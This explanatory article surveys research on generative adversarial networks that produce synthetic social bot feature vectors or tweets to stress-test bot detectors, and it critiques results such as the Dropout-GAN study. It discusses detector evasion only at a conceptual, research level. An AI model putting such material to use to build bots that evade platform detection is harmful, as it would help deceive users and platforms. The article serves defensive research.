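# Adversarial generators that imitate social bot accounts, and whether they can defeat bot detectors

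## What are social bots, bot detectors and adversarial generators?

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or largely by software. Some bots openly share news or disaster warnings. Others pose as people to inflate a follower count, promote a stock or spread a political message. Platforms and researchers mostly try to find this second kind, using detectors, which are models that label an account as human or bot. Since about 2018, some researchers have also built generators, which are models that produce synthetic accounts or the behaviour and posts of such accounts, to test detectors on kinds of bots that nobody has released yet. What these tests show depends heavily on how terms are defined, starting with "bot".

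Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a bot. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, attributes this partly to differences between disciplines, since computer scientists look at activity levels and automation while social scientists look at political and social effects. Many accounts are also hybrids, run jointly by a person and a program. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, include any account that algorithms control in part, while the strictest of the definitions compared in *Exploring social bots* (2024) requires an intention to mimic and perhaps alter human behaviour. This disagreement affects detectors because they learn from accounts that people have labelled. Labellers also make mistakes. In an experiment that Cresci describes, experienced social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones only 24%.

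### From an account to a feature vector

A detector does not work on the profile page that a person would look at. It works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that stands for the account. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, used 20 such numbers, all of them computed from the profile data that Twitter (now X) supplied with each account. Take an invented account, @rosa_trail2291, which somebody opened 125 days, or 3,000 hours, ago. Ten of its numbers would look like this:

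| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Posts | 6,000 |
| Followers | 150 |
| Accounts it follows | 2,500 |
| Posts per hour | 6,000 / 3,000 = 2 |
| New followers per hour | 150 / 3,000 = 0.05 |
| Followers divided by accounts followed | 150 / 2,500 = 0.06 |
| Characters in the screen name | 14 |
| Digits in the screen name | 4 |
| Characters in "Hiker. Coffee. Opinions are my own." | 35 |
| Verified (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 |

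The account is now the vector (6000, 150, 2500, 2, 0.05, 0.06, 14, 4, 35, 0). It has posted twice an hour, day and night, for four months, and it follows 17 accounts for every follower it has. Both behaviors look suspicious, but neither alone proves that the account is a bot, so the detector has to weigh all the entries together.

Other vectors are much longer. In *Social Media Bot Detection using Dropout-GAN*, Shukla, Jureček and Stamp (2023) used a Twitter dataset called MGTAB, which describes each account with 788 numbers, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. A language model produced some of these numbers from text in 54 languages. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest information gain, those that most reduce uncertainty about whether an account is a bot. The ratio of followers to accounts followed ranked highest. The synthetic accounts in their experiment are also vectors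 of this kind, with no profiles on any platform.

### Three families of detector

The oldest family of detectors uses profile data and activity. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), which describes an early public detector called Bot or Not?, reports that user metadata are among the most predictive features and the easiest to interpret. Early versions of its successor, Botometer, computed over 1,000 features per account and fed them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the account as "bot" or "human". The account's bot score is the share of trees that choose "bot". A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot, though users often read it that way. *Socialbots on Fire* (2021) reports about 90% accuracy from a far smaller set of simple profile statistics. Detectors that use only such statistics are also fast, since Twitter's limits allowed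 profile lookups for 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for Botometer. However, a bot's operator can change many of these numbers directly.

Text detectors examine what an account writes. Early ones measured features such as repetition, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and later ones use neural language models that represent the meaning of whole posts. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, observed that bots tend to use cues that are easy to automate, such as extra hashtags and positive terms, while humans more often do things that require following a conversation, such as replying in a thread. Fluent language models weaken this kind of evidence, so Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, an overview that dates from 2023, expects methods built on linguistic patterns to struggle.

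Detectors in the third family examine an account's connections. They treat accounts as points in a graph and follows, mentions or retweets as the lines between them. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* explains that humans tend to follow humans and bots tend to follow bots, so an account's neighbours help to show which it is. A graph neural network uses this by repeatedly mixing each account's vector with those of its neighbours before it assigns a label. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, call this the dominant approach of recent years (their scheme has the same three families, except that it puts behaviour with text). However, collecting the connections takes a long time, and some groups of bots have built networks that resemble human ones.

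### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are bots and 800 are human. That is close to the mix that Ng and Carley report for social media chatter about global events. A confusion table sorts the outcomes:

| | Labelled "bot" | Labelled "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Humans | 100 | 700 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here (150 + 700) / 1,000 = 85%. Precision is the share of accounts labelled "bot" that are bots, here 150 / 250 = 60%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector catches, here 150 / 200 = 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it is low whenever either is low. A detector that labelled all 1,000 accounts as bots would have perfect recall but an F1 score of only 0.33.

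If 80% of the accounts in a test set are human, a program that labels every account "human" will be 80% accurate, so a detector with 85% accuracy is only five percentage points better. Shukla and colleagues tested their detector on about 746 humans and 304 bots, where the same program would be 71% accurate.

An accuracy of 50% means that a detector's labels carry no information only when the test set has equal numbers of bots and humans. With equal numbers, a guesser that ignores the account and answers "bot" some fixed share of the time will be right half the time on average, whatever that share is. With 200 bots and 800 humans, its expected accuracy can be anything from 20% to 80%, depending on the share. A detector with 50% accuracy on those accounts may still be doing better than guessing. For example, it could catch all 200 bots and correctly label only 300 of the humans, which makes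 500 correct labels out of 1,000, but every account it labels as human would be human.

Even when a detector's labels carry no information, the scores used to assign them may carry some. Accuracy depends on the cutoff above which a score counts as "bot", and a badly placed cutoff can make a detector inaccurate even if it ranks bots above humans. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that the detector gives a random bot a higher score than a random human, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accounts in the table form 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one bot and one human. If the yes-or-no labels are used as the scores, the bot ranks higher in 105,000 pairs and ties in 50,000, so the AUC is (105,000 + 25,000) / 160,000, or about 0.81.

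Precision falls as bots become rarer, but AUC does not change. In their 2024 chapter, Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017 were bots. If 9% of accounts were bots, a detector with the same 75% recall that still wrongly flagged one human in eight would have a precision of about 37%, so most of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

Detectors that score well on one dataset also often do badly on another. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found that a random forest reached a perfect AUC when they trained and tested it on any single dataset. When they trained it on one and tested it on another, the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, apparently because the labels in the two datasets contradicted each other. Qiao and colleagues trained detectors on older datasets and tested them on two later ones, Fox-2023 and TwiBot-2020. On Fox-2023, a collection of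 bots that run on language models, simple profile-based detectors had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for humans and for bots) between 0.23 and 0.36. A text detector scored 0.80 on Fox-2023 but 0.49 on TwiBot-2020. The method that Qiao and colleagues designed for the problem scored 0.94 and 0.77. Nobody had trained a generator against any of these detectors, so when a detector does badly on generated accounts, unfamiliar data may be part of the reason.

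### From reacting to bots to simulating them

Researchers got the idea of simulating bots from the way detectors become outdated. Cresci surveyed more than 230 detectors published since 2010 and found a recurring cycle. Early detectors examined accounts one at a time, assuming that each bot would have some feature that gave it away. This worked for the crude bots of the years up to about 2011. Developers then produced bots with more connections and more varied messages, and researchers built a classifier to detect them. That classifier failed to detect a third wave of bots, which spread from 2016. In one comparison, platforms had removed 60% of the older bots but only 5% of the newer ones.

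From 2012–13, several teams began designing detectors that examine groups of accounts. A sophisticated bot may look normal alone, but a hundred accounts under one operator tend to act in similar ways, which leaves traces. One such detector encodes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. By 2018, researchers were proposing more new detectors for groups than for individual accounts.

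Cresci argues that both approaches are reactive, because work on a detector can start only after someone notices a new kind of bot evading detection, and the bots operate more or less freely until that work is finished. Researchers can instead make the difficult cases themselves. The first papers to do so appeared in 2018 and 2019. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) mentions two of them, one that combined automatic and manual actions to make bots that a detector classified as human, and another that used evolutionary algorithms to improve its bots. These efforts were ingenious but narrow. Cresci proposed a more general tool, the generative adversarial network. At that point, researchers had used such networks to generate some extra training examples of bots, but not to train a better bot detector. Later work simulated bots in other ways, such as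 the reinforcement learning used in *Socialbots on Fire*. Ferrara suggests producing test data with generative agents, which are simulated users that run on language models.

Cresci also saw that researchers would have to show that the invented bots are realistic and resemble future malicious accounts, which is still difficult.

### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method that uses two neural networks and a supply of random numbers. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other until nobody can tell counterfeit money from real money.

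The generator G takes a list of random numbers, called noise and written z, and turns it into a record of the same form as the real data (here, a feature vector). Shukla and colleagues used 100 random numbers for each record. The second network, the discriminator D, takes a real or generated record and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the record is real. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts D so that its output rises on real records and falls on generated ones, and the next adjusts G so that D's output on generated records rises. G never receives a real record, so it gets information about the real data only through D.

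In symbols, the two networks play this game:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real records x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Neither term can rise above zero, and a confident mistake by D costs a great deal: an output of 0.9 for a real record contributes log 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and an output of 0.1 contributes −2.3. Training D pushes V up, and training G pushes it down. (Early on, when D rejects every generated record with confidence, the second term gives G almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point.)

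Now hold G still and look for the best possible D. Let p_data(x) be the density of the real data at x, roughly how common such records are, and p_g(x) the density of the generator's output there. At each x, the best output y is the one that maximises p_data(x) log y + p_g(x) log(1 − y). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data(x) / y = p_g(x) / (1 − y), and therefore

best D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

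If vectors like that of @rosa_trail2291 are three times as common among real accounts as among generated ones, D's best output for them is 0.75. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), the output approaches 1 where real data dominate and 0 where generated data do. When the imitation is perfect, p_g equals p_data at every x, so the best output is 1/2 everywhere and V equals log 1/2 + log 1/2 = −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest V that G can reach against the best D, and that G can reach it only by matching the real data exactly.

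That 1/2 assumes that half of the records D receives are real, a condition that Ian Goodfellow states in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). If 80% were real, the best D facing a perfect imitation would output 0.8 every time, and it would be right 80% of the time by calling everything real. A perfect imitation reduces the best discriminator to 1/2, but an output of 1/2 doesn't prove that the imitation is perfect. An actual discriminator may output 1/2 because it is weak, or because its training stopped while the generator's continued. The formula also covers only how well the generator copies the existing dataset, which is a particularly important limit for bots because future bots are not in that dataset.

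Training is also not guaranteed to reach the end point. The proof of convergence assumes that the generator's distribution can be adjusted directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the two networks may keep undoing each other's progress.

The most common harmful result is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output however much the noise varies. This seems to happen because D scores each generated record separately, regardless of whether it differs from the others. If D currently rates one type of record as the most likely to be real, G can improve its score most by turning all noise into that type. D then adapts, G moves to another type, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common.

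Shukla and colleagues encountered this collapse with bot data. After about 25 epochs (passes through the training data), their generator was producing far more synthetic bots than synthetic humans, and by epoch 30 the ratio was nearly 50 to 1. They fixed this by training one generator against several discriminators. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) derived a training objective that addresses the problem in a more principled way, though they tested it on images. An undetected collapse would be especially misleading in bot research, because a generator that repeats one successful profile could get past a fixed detector (one that nobody updates in response) every time, even though its profiles would be a very poor sample of future bots.

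### Human or bot, real or generated

The discriminator in a standard GAN has to decide whether a record comes from the real dataset or from the generator. This is the real-or-generated task. A bot detector has to decide whether an account belongs to a person or a bot, which is the human-or-bot task. The correct answers differ:

| Record | Human-or-bot task | Real-or-generated task |
|---|---|---|
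| Real human account | human | real |
| Real bot account | bot | real |
| Generated imitation of a human account | human | generated |
| Generated imitation of a bot account | bot | generated |

(The human-or-bot answers in the last two rows are labels that researchers attach to the generated records. No account exists in either case.)

If a generator imitated real bots perfectly, no discriminator could tell real bots from generated ones with more than 50% accuracy, given equal numbers of each. But the generated bots would have the same feature vectors as real ones, in the same proportions, so a human-or-bot detector that catches 75% of real bots would also catch 75% of the generated ones. To evade that detector, a generated bot needs a feature vector that the detector labels "human", which imitating real bots does not ensure.

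The two tasks are easy to confuse because one network can do both. In the design Cresci sketched, the discriminator separates legitimate accounts from malicious ones, whether real or generated, so it performs the human-or-bot task with extra examples. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes a classifier with one additional class for generated records. Applied to bots, it would have three outputs (human, bot and generated), and the human and bot probabilities would add up to the probability that the record is real. Shukla and colleagues used a single discriminator for both tasks. It scored 99.3% at telling humans from bots, and 48% when they repurposed it to tell real records from generated ones.

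## How does an adversarial generator produce a synthetic bot account?

Researchers have used two basic designs, one that turns random numbers into a feature vector and one that writes a post word by word. A discriminator guides the generator's training in both, but its feedback reaches the generator differently because words, unlike numbers, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### Generating feature vectors

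In *Detecting Malicious Social Robots with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) had data on 1,971 human accounts but only 462 bots, so a detector would have few examples of bots to learn from. The usual remedy for this imbalance is oversampling, which creates extra examples of the rarer class. One standard method, SMOTE, takes two similar bots and picks a random point on the line between their vectors. Two bots with 0.06 and 0.10 followers per account followed might yield a third with 0.07. A related method, ADASYN, also varies how many new examples it makes from each bot. Wu and colleagues used a GAN instead, expecting it to learn the overall distribution of the bot data.

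Each account was described by 11 numbers, most of which concern behaviour. These include the average number of hashtags, mentions and links per tweet, the share of tweets that are retweets, and how much the tweets vary in length and punctuation. The generator turned three random numbers into a vector of these 11 values for a synthetic account, and the discriminator tried to distinguish such vectors from those of real bots. This stage used no human accounts.

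Wu and colleagues searched more than 8,000 combinations of settings and kept the one that brought the discriminator's accuracy closest to 50%, the goal in this design. The resulting accuracy of 49.04% is weak evidence that the generator imitates bot accounts well. The discriminator had only three units in its middle layer, so it may have been too weak to do better. The result may also be partly due to luck, since it was the best of thousands of runs.

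The researchers then added generated bots to the training data until the two classes were equal in size. They trained a separate neural network to tell humans from bots and tested it on real accounts they had set aside. The F1 score rose from 0.922 without oversampling to 0.966 with the GAN, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, although the paper's text lists it as 7. The best of five other oversampling methods, a version of SMOTE that concentrates on bots near the border between the classes, reached 0.958. Recall rose from 0.899 to 0.956, but the test set held at most about 154 bots, so the network caught fewer than ten more of them.

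The GAN's lead also depended on how many bots it generated. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tried five amounts, and the GAN gave the highest F1 score at three of them, while a SMOTE variant and ADASYN each did at one. The experiments support only a small advantage for the GAN over much simpler methods.

### Choosing the type of bot

A plain GAN gives its user no control over which kind of bot it generates. Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali (2022), in *CALEB*, wanted that control because spam bots and political bots behave differently, and a detector might need examples of both. They combined 24 datasets, which together held about 69,000 accounts, each described by 310 features. They sorted the bots by type and dropped a miscellaneous group, which left six classes: humans, spam bots, social bots (here, bots that try to attract followers), political bots, self-declared bots and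 cyborgs (bots that a person monitors). The classes were uneven, with 17,071 spam bots but only 497 political bots.

Their first design is a conditional GAN. The generator receives 128 random numbers together with a label c that names the desired class, and returns 310 features. The discriminator receives the same label alongside each record. The objective is the ordinary GAN objective with the label added:

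min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x | c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | c)))]

The discriminator now estimates whether a record is a real example of class c. A generated record that resembles a typical spam bot therefore scores badly if its label is "political bot".

The second design, called an auxiliary classifier GAN or AC-GAN, withholds the label from the discriminator and makes it predict the class. The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether the record is real or generated and one for its class. Two quantities measure how well it does:

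L_S = E[log P(real | real record)] + E[log P(generated | generated record)]

L_C = E[log P(correct class | real record)] + E[log P(correct class | generated record)]

Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise L_S + L_C, so that it correctly identifies both whether a record is real and which class it belongs to. It adjusts the generator to maximise L_C − L_S. The generator's score therefore rises when the discriminator classifies its records as real, and also when it assigns them to their intended class, such as spam bot.

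Using the conditional GAN to correct class imbalance barely changed the random forest's performance. Trained on the original data, the random forest had an F1 score of 0.876. Adding two generated records for each real one raised the F1 score to 0.879 but lowered accuracy from 0.890 to 0.889. ADASYN gave an F1 score of 0.874 but higher recall. Dialektakis and colleagues concluded that correcting the imbalance was unnecessary for the random forest.

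They mainly wanted to simulate how bots evolve. They compared the synthetic records with the originals and found that ADASYN nearly reproduced the original distribution, while the two GANs departed further from it. They interpreted these departures as the kind of variety that future bots might show. When they added GAN records to the test set, the F1 score and recall of a random forest trained only on real data fell below 50%.

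The random forest's apparent mistakes may instead reflect flaws in the generator. A GAN is trained to match the original distribution, so any departure from it is an error by that standard. In the test, the random forest had to classify each record, and the correct class for a generated record was the label given to the generator. If the generator produced a poor imitation of a cyborg, the random forest could be marked wrong for classifying it as something else.

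Dialektakis and colleagues acknowledged that simulated bots were not an ideal test, and so turned to real ones. They trained a random forest on accounts from a 2011 dataset, with and without AC-GAN records, and tested it on three later datasets:

| Test data | Accuracy, 2011 data only | With ADASYN | With AC-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilani (2017) | 59.3% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Varol (2017) | 79.2% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
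| Cresci-Stock (2018) | 57.1% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The AC-GAN helped each time, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. (The paper's "almost 10%" for the last dataset is a relative increase.) These results are better evidence than the simulated test, because the later bots were real and the generator had no access to them. But the detector still mislabelled more than a third of the accounts in two of the three datasets.

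### Generating text

A generator of feature vectors improves by small corrections. Suppose it outputs 0.30 for the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Because the discriminator is a smooth function of its inputs, the training algorithm can compute the gradient, which shows whether 0.31 would score better, and trace it back through the generator to adjust its weights.

The discriminator's gradient can't pass back through generated text, because words are discrete. A text generator calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then draws one. If it draws "coffee", the gradient might favour something slightly different, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "coffee" to "tea". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, identified this as one of two obstacles to using GANs for text. The other is that a discriminator can score only a complete sentence, so its score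 doesn't show which words were good.

SeqGAN replaces the gradient with a reward. It treats writing as a series of decisions, each choosing the next word based on the words so far. When the sentence is complete, the discriminator's output becomes the reward. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a review of such methods, explains that the underlying objective is still that of the original GAN.

To judge a word in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN completes the sentence several times at random and averages the scores:

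Q(words so far, next word) = [D(completion 1) + … + D(completion N)] / N

Suppose the real data are tweets from spam bots, and the generator has written "Download this free". It gives the words "app" and "afternoon" a probability of one half each. Three completions that start with "app" score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. Three that start with "afternoon" score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.2. The generator's expected reward at this point is 0.45. Training raises the probability of words whose average is above that and lowers the probability of the rest, so "app" becomes more likely. In symbols, the generator's weights θ move in the direction

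E[Σ_t ∇ log G(word t | earlier words) × Q(earlier words, word t)]

The gradient in this expression applies to the generator's own probabilities, which are continuous. Nothing has to pass back through the chosen word.

The generator first learns to predict the next word in real sentences. Adversarial training comes after that and is easily destabilized. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator fell behind the generator and gave it misleading rewards.

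The SeqGAN experiments used artificial sequences, music, Chinese poems and speeches by Barack Obama, but not bot accounts. In the poetry test, 70 experts judged 60 poems of only 20 characters each: 20 real ones, 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a generator with only the ordinary training. The experts accepted SeqGAN's poems as human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinary generator and 60% for real poems. Large language models have since made fluent text of any length easy to produce without a discriminator.

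Najari, Salehi and Farahbakhsh (2022), in *GANBOT*, tried SeqGAN on tweets by bots but had difficulty training it. Both of their networks were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and retain information about earlier words. The rewards were too small to guide the generator much, and the training showed signs of mode collapse. After 30 to 50 passes through the data, the discriminator could no longer separate human tweets from bot tweets.

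GANBOT was redesigned to produce a better bot detector. It has a generator that writes bot tweets, a discriminator that separates real bot tweets from generated ones, and a classifier that separates human tweets from bot tweets. The generator and the classifier share one LSTM layer. Training alternates between classifying real tweets and training the generator against the discriminator. Both steps adjust the shared layer, so the classifier can use what the layer learns about bots' word patterns from the adversarial training. Training stops when the classifier is good enough, regardless of how well the generator performs.

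GANBOT has another way to avoid the problem of discrete words. The discriminator receives the generator's word probabilities instead of words drawn from them, so the gradient can pass through. A position in a generated tweet might then be 60% "coffee" and 40% "tea", a mixture that no real tweet contains.

Najari and colleagues used a public dataset of 3,474 human accounts with about 8.4 million tweets and 4,912 spambots with about 3.5 million. The spambots promoted an Italian political candidate, paid mobile apps or products on Amazon. The study compared GANBOT with the contextual LSTM, an earlier text detector that resembles GANBOT's classifier without the adversarial training. In the best configuration, GANBOT raised accuracy from 0.949 to 0.951 and the F1 score from 0.951 to 0.958. The results improved in all four configurations, but by so little that chance differences between training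 runs could matter.

### Imitating known bots

Wu et al., Dialektakis et al., and Najari et al. all built generators to improve bot detectors. The discriminators compared generated bots with real bots, so training rewarded the generators for resembling bots that researchers had already found and labelled, not for passing as human. In the AC-GAN, training also rewarded the generator for producing bots that were easy to classify as the intended type.

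This limits what we can learn about evasion from these generators. A perfect copy of a bot is as easy to detect as the original, so any synthetic bot that escapes a detector does so by accident, where the copy is poor. To simulate a bot that adapts to a detector, a generator must either include the detector's human-or-bot verdict in its objective or produce cases that the known data do not cover. ODDS, a system that Dialektakis and colleagues review, takes the second approach by generating examples for empty regions of the feature space.

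### Is the output an account?

Some feature vectors describe accounts that could not exist. The earlier example, @rosa_trail2291, has 6,000 posts at 2 per hour and 150 followers gained at 0.05 per hour, and both imply an age of 3,000 hours, or 125 days. If a generator changes only the posting rate, to 5 per hour, the posts imply an age of 50 days while the followers still imply 125. The generator might also output 3.7 digits in the screen name, or 0.4 for "verified", which has to be 0 or 1.

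The real data contain no such mistakes, so a generator can make them only if it imitates the data imperfectly. The objectives above include no rule against impossible combinations, so the only safeguard is a discriminator that has learned to detect them.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, provide terms for this gap. They worked on malicious software, but their definitions are general. The problem space contains the real objects, such as apps or accounts. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z), and the detector assigns its label to x. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the detector gives x + δ the label that the attacker wants. A problem-space attack looks for a series of changes T to the object itself, such that the detector gives φ(T(z)) that label and T(z) still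 works. (A GAN starts from random numbers and not from an existing object, but its output is in the feature space all the same.)

Going from a vector back to an object is difficult because φ usually has no inverse. Several objects can share one vector, and some vectors match no object. Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on a real object, and all four apply to accounts. First, the attacker must be able to make the change, so an operator can rewrite a profile description but cannot alter the date the account was opened. Second, the object must keep its function, so a spam bot must still deliver its links. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the change must survive any processing before the detector, such as the removal of duplicate posts.

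Meeting these constraints also changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, written η. The real object therefore ends up at x + δ + η instead of x + δ, and the detector may label the two points differently.

The Twitter dataset MGTAB shows how wide the gap between a generated vector and an actual account can be. *MGTAB* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes each account with 788 numbers, 20 from the profile and 768 from tweets. A multilingual language model called LaBSE converts each tweet into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Shi and colleagues average the embeddings of all the account's tweets. To build an account that matches a generated vector, somebody would have to write a collection of tweets whose embeddings have the right average.

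There may be no collection of tweets whose embeddings average to the generated vector. The number of possible tweets is finite, so their embeddings are separate points, and most lists of 768 numbers match none of them. An average of thousands of embeddings can come close to many of the points in between, but it can never lie outside the range of the embeddings. Even when a matching collection exists, very different collections can have the same average, so the vector does not determine what the bot would say.

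Changing an average also has side effects. Suppose the operator of @rosa_trail2291 wanted to shift the average of its 6,000 tweets towards a new target. Adding 3,000 tweets with exactly the target average would move the overall average only a third of the way and increase the number of posts by half.

The records that Shukla and colleagues generated from MGTAB are even further from being actual accounts. The 100 features they kept are the 20 profile features and only 80 of the 768 text numbers, so the other 688 text numbers are undefined.

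Privacy research gives some idea of how hard it is to turn embeddings back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) notes that checking every possible text is infeasible. Its method, Vec2Text, trains one model to guess the text and another to correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. In its strongest reported setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly (tokens are words or pieces of words). *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer embedding models and texts of 60 to 80 characters. Exact recovery reached 47.4% for questions and instructions about health and 24.5% for general instructions, though the reconstructed prose was usually close to the original.

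These results probably overstate how well text can be recovered from a synthetic bot's vector. Each embedding tested came from one real text, so a correct answer existed. A generated vector may not match any text, and in MGTAB it represents an average over many tweets.

A generator that outputs only a vector also gives the synthetic account no connections to other accounts, so it cannot test a detector that uses them. MGTAB records seven kinds of these connections, such as following, replying and sharing a link, and the most accurate detector in Shi and colleagues' comparison used some of them.

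Text generators have less of this problem. SeqGAN generates actual words, so a bot could post its output. But a tweet is only part of an account, which also has a profile, a posting schedule and followers.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient. If no permissible change to the feature vector gets past the detector, no change to the real object will either. But a real object with the features that evade the detector may not exist. Proving sufficiency requires assuming that the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, which is realistic for the pixels of an image but not for the age of an account.

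In some fields, attackers can nevertheless close the gap. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app on average, and got them past a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it. Wu, Dialektakis, Najari, Shukla and their colleagues did not try to build working accounts from their generated records. Testing a detector on their synthetic bots can therefore reveal its weak spots, but cannot show whether a real bot could exploit them.

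## Did a trained generator make its detector's accuracy collapse?

Shukla and colleagues reported that their detector scored 99.3% on one task and 48% on a different one, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse the detector became at finding bots. The exact value of the lower score still gives a hint about what the generator produced.

The study was Shukla's master's project at San José State University, and it appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and in a journal in 2024. In the abstract of the journal version, Shukla and colleagues conclude that the generator "can be used to evade such a classification technique".

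### The MGTAB accounts

Shi and colleagues built MGTAB, the dataset in this experiment, around a single online debate, over Japan's plan to release nuclear wastewater into the ocean. They chose 100 accounts active in the debate, followed their connections outwards and collected up to 10,000 recent tweets per account. This gave them about 1.55 million accounts. They removed isolated accounts and those with little relation to the debate, which left 410,199.

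Nine experts then labelled each of 10,199 accounts as human or bot, and the majority vote gave 7,451 humans and 2,748 bots. Three other experts checked a random tenth of the labels and found 97.8% correct on average, compared with 80% and 90.5% for two other well-known Twitter datasets. The labels are therefore accurate by the standards of the field, but a score on MGTAB is weak evidence about bots unrelated to this debate.

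Shukla and colleagues used the feature vectors and ignored the connections between accounts. They tried vectors of several lengths, and their GAN did best with the 100 most informative features. They trained on 80% of the labelled accounts, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%.

Shukla and colleagues report 10,499 labelled accounts in MGTAB, which is 300 too many. *SAHG* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent comparison of detectors, also gives the total as 10,199. The difference may be more than a typing error, because the test sets Shukla and colleagues used also have too many bots. A tenth of MGTAB would contain about 745 humans and 275 bots, but their test sets averaged 746 humans and 304 bots. That is about 30 extra bots, as if somebody had added 300 to the full dataset. Shukla and colleagues mention no such addition.

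### A detector with 99.3% accuracy

The first experiment used an ordinary GAN with one change. The discriminator had to tell humans from bots, among both real and generated records, so the generated records served as extra training examples. Shukla and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and named the best discriminator D*. It labelled 99.3% of the test accounts correctly. (Their tables list this score under "Dropout-GAN", although D* came from the ordinary GAN.)

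They also tested four standard methods on MGTAB, and the best, a random forest, reached 90.49% accuracy. They give the best earlier accuracy as 96.59%, from a graph neural network called MSGS, but that result is from a different dataset. *Muti-scale Graph Neural Network with Signed-attention for Social Bot Detection* (2023), by several of MGTAB's creators, reports it for Cresci-15, an older and easier collection on which most detectors exceed 95%. On MGTAB, MSGS reached 87.71% when trained on 10% of the accounts and 93.53% when trained on 40%.

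Later results are similar. *RABot* (2026) introduced a graph-based detector with 91.16% accuracy on MGTAB and reports between 83.6% and 90.3% for seven others.

| Detector | Who reports it | Accuracy on MGTAB |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar accounts) | Shukla and colleagues | 82.94% |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between the classes) | Shukla and colleagues | 88.62% |
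| Multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) | Shukla and colleagues | 89.22% |
| Random forest | Shukla and colleagues | 90.49% |
| Random forest | Shi and colleagues | 89.5% |
| RGT, a graph neural network | Shi and colleagues | 92.1% |
| RABot | *RABot* | 91.16% |
| MSGS, with the most training data | *Muti-scale Graph Neural Network with Signed-attention for Social Bot Detection* | 93.53% |
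| D* | Shukla and colleagues | 99.3% |

With the comparison corrected, the 99.3% accuracy is more surprising. It amounts to about 7 mistakes on 1,050 test accounts, whereas 93.53% would be about 68. D* even agreed with the labels more often than the three experts who checked them did.

Such a lead is hard to explain. D* has the same kind of layers as a multilayer perceptron, which scored ten points lower, though the perceptron used 50 features, the number that suited the standard methods best. The generated training examples don't seem to be the reason either, since Shukla and colleagues found that the proportion of generated data made little difference. In earlier studies, GANs improved detectors by a few points at most.

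The way Shukla and colleagues selected D* may be part of the explanation. They ranked the settings by accuracy on test data, which favours a discriminator that happens to suit the test accounts. They also write that they ran this search on all the labelled accounts. If some accounts were in both the training and the test data, the measured accuracy could be far too high. The split they describe should have prevented that, but readers can't tell from the paper whether they kept to it during the search.

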